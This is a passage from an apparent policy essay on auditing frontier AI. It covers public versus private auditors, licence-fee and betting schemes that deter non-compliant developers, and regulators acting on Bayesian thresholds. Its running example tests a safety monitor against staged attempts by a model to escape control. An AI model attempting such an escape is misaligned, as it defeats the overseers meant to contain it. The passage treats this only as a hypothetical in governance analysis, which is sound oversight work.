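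For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals or concern critical risks such as national security. Private auditors, under public oversight, could handle most governance and security audits, along with standard tests that only query the model. In the running example, officials might help test the monitor against a model trying to escape, while a private firm checks whether night staff have the authority to act.

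This division seems sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study shows who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Governments may have taken over aviation safety for political reasons unrelated to accuracy. Stein and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They assume that a regime works best when the auditor's strengths match the demands of the industry.

They also estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. They scaled other agencies' staff to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from medical device regulation gives 100 to 200 people, aviation 600 to 900, and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000, although only about 40 officials work on nuclear cybersecurity today. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits when there are only a handful of developers. The mix of skills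 is more informative, since 70% to 90% of the relevant staff in aviation and medical devices are technical specialists.

Public auditing needn't be permanent. In several of the industries, officials learned from years of access to companies, wrote more standardised guidelines, and could then leave more of the work to private auditors. A regulator that starts by outsourcing everything would miss that experience. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues note that even California, which has a frontier AI law, still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

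### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A regulator can also set the rules so that developers with bad safeguards don't apply. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with drug trials. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of being approved. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it won't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average, so it will.

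In general, a trial or audit deters a cheat only if

*f*R ≤ C

where *f* is the chance of a false pass, R the value of approval and C the cost of applying. With the illustrative false pass rate of 0.40, a developer that knows its safeguard is broken will apply whenever approval is worth more than 2.5 times the cost. If an audit costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the false pass rate would have to be 0.001 or less. An auditor would need to find about 3,000 planted faults without a miss to demonstrate that. Raising the fee is easier. At a false pass rate of 0.05, a fee of $50 million would do.

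The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may face this problem in extreme cases, where a company can expect to profit from submitting a drug it knows doesn't work. Bates and colleagues assume that final trials cost $50 million and that a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of succeeding in both of two separate trials. A company that knowingly submits a placebo then loses $44 million on average if approval is worth $10 billion, but gains $13 million if approval is worth $100 billion. If the FDA accepted success in either trial, the company would gain $444 million on average even with approval worth $10 billion. These figures leave out lawsuits, lost reputation and other checks that would discourage a company from trying.

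*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to AI. The developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence lets it earn more if its test results are good than if they are bad, up to a fixed cap. The regulator designs the menu so that no developer that breaks the rule can expect to recover its fee from any licence, while every developer that follows the rule can expect to profit from at least one. Developers that know they would fail then choose to stay out.

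One version works like a series of bets. Suppose a monitor must catch more than 90% of staged escape attempts. After each test, the regulator multiplies the value of the licence, which starts at the amount of the fee, by

1 + λ(*h* − 0.90)

where *h* is 1 if the monitor catches the attempt and 0 if it misses, and λ is a stake that the developer chooses before each test. With an illustrative stake of 0.5, a catch multiplies the licence by 1.05 and a miss by 0.55. A monitor that catches exactly 90% gains nothing on average, because 0.90 × 1.05 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 1, and no other stake would help. If the monitor catches 99 of 100 attempts, the licence grows to 69 times the fee. If it catches only 90, the licence shrinks to a fifth of the fee.

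Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind exists only if no mixture of rule-breaking systems produces evidence that looks compliant. (Strictly, the forbidden distributions of evidence must form a closed, convex set.) A minimum, such as the 90% above, meets this condition. A rule that a monitor must raise an alarm in 2% to 8% of sessions fails it, because a developer could switch at random between one monitor that never raises an alarm and another that raises one in 10% of sessions. The alarm rate could then average 5%, although both monitors break the rule. A regulator can use the theorem to find such loopholes before publishing a standard.

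Their main experiment used two image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. One tended to rely on the picture's background, which the rule forbade, and the other did so less. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant classifier's licence grew to the cap, while the non-compliant one's never recovered the fee. But the researchers defined the forbidden behaviour using a model trained in the same way as the one they wanted to exclude. The experiment shows that the scheme works when the regulator knows what the fault looks like, which is often the hard part with frontier AI.

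AI developers also release systems in stages, and a developer might stop testing when its results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) show how to allow for both in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*. In the betting scheme, a rule-breaking developer's licence has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching ten times the fee, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a hundred times the fee. For an illustrative fee of $10 million, the regulator could therefore allow $50 million of earnings at the first milestone and another $500 million at the second. Whenever it chose to stop testing, a rule-breaker would expect to earn at most $50 million/10 + $500 million/100, or $10 million, which only covers the fee.

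Even if the regulator shifts the burden of proof, it still needs an accurate auditor. If the auditor overlooks half of the monitor's misses, a monitor that catches 85% of attempts will appear to catch 92.5%, and after 100 tests its licence will be worth 3.5 times the fee on average. The regulator could correct for this by requiring a recorded catch rate of 95%, but only if it knew what share of misses the auditor overlooks. The scheme also deters only developers that would fail the tested condition, so a developer with an excellent monitor but a negligent night shift would still pay the fee.

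The scheme also assumes that developers know how good their own systems are, but an overconfident developer will pay the fee in good faith. A cap on earnings does little about dangers inside the company, where a model can cause harm before it has earned anything. High fees would work best for a narrow, measurable requirement on a product the developer wants to sell, and smaller firms would need some allowance.

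### Whether regulators can act on probabilities

A lawyer might object that an agency can't refuse approval just because a formula gave 0.71. The developer would ask where the false pass rate came from, and a guess would be hard to defend in court. Officials may also find the calculation too unfamiliar to use, or they may use it to hide a political choice.

Medicine regulators already work with stated probabilities. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, summarised in its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), includes advice on choosing the criteria for a successful trial. Xtalks' *FDA draft guidance sets expectations for Bayesian methods in clinical trials* gives the example of defining success as at least a 97.5% posterior probability that a treatment's effect is large enough. The lawyers Wilson, Mortillo and Sankaran, in *FDA signals long-awaited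 embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, read the guidance as affirming that the agency's drug and biologics centres may base decisions on posterior probabilities when they have credible outside data for the prior. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a company that wants a purely Bayesian design must agree with the FDA on its operating characteristics, including how often the trial would give a wrong answer.

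The precedent helps more with the principle than with the numbers, because a drug trial produces data on many patients, whereas an AI regulator may have one report and two guessed error rates. But to make a defensible decision, the regulator only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. In the illustrative example, a pass on the usual test can't bring the probability to 0.90 whatever the false pass rate, so the regulator can decline to rely on it without defending any figure for the auditor's accuracy. It would still have to defend its prior and its estimate of how many deficient developers have working monitors, and it could publish a range for each.

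The regulator can also turn the threshold into a rule that doesn't mention probability. With the illustrative prior and the sharper test, a false pass rate of 0.10 gives a posterior of just over 0.90. An auditor that finds all of 29 varied planted faults has shown, with 95% confidence, that its false pass rate on such faults is at most 0.10. The regulator could therefore publish a rule that a pass counts towards approval only if the auditor has found all 29 planted faults and the audit covers at least 19 in every 20 items on the regulator's list of ways to miss the standard. Developers would know the requirements in advance, and a court could check whether they had met them.
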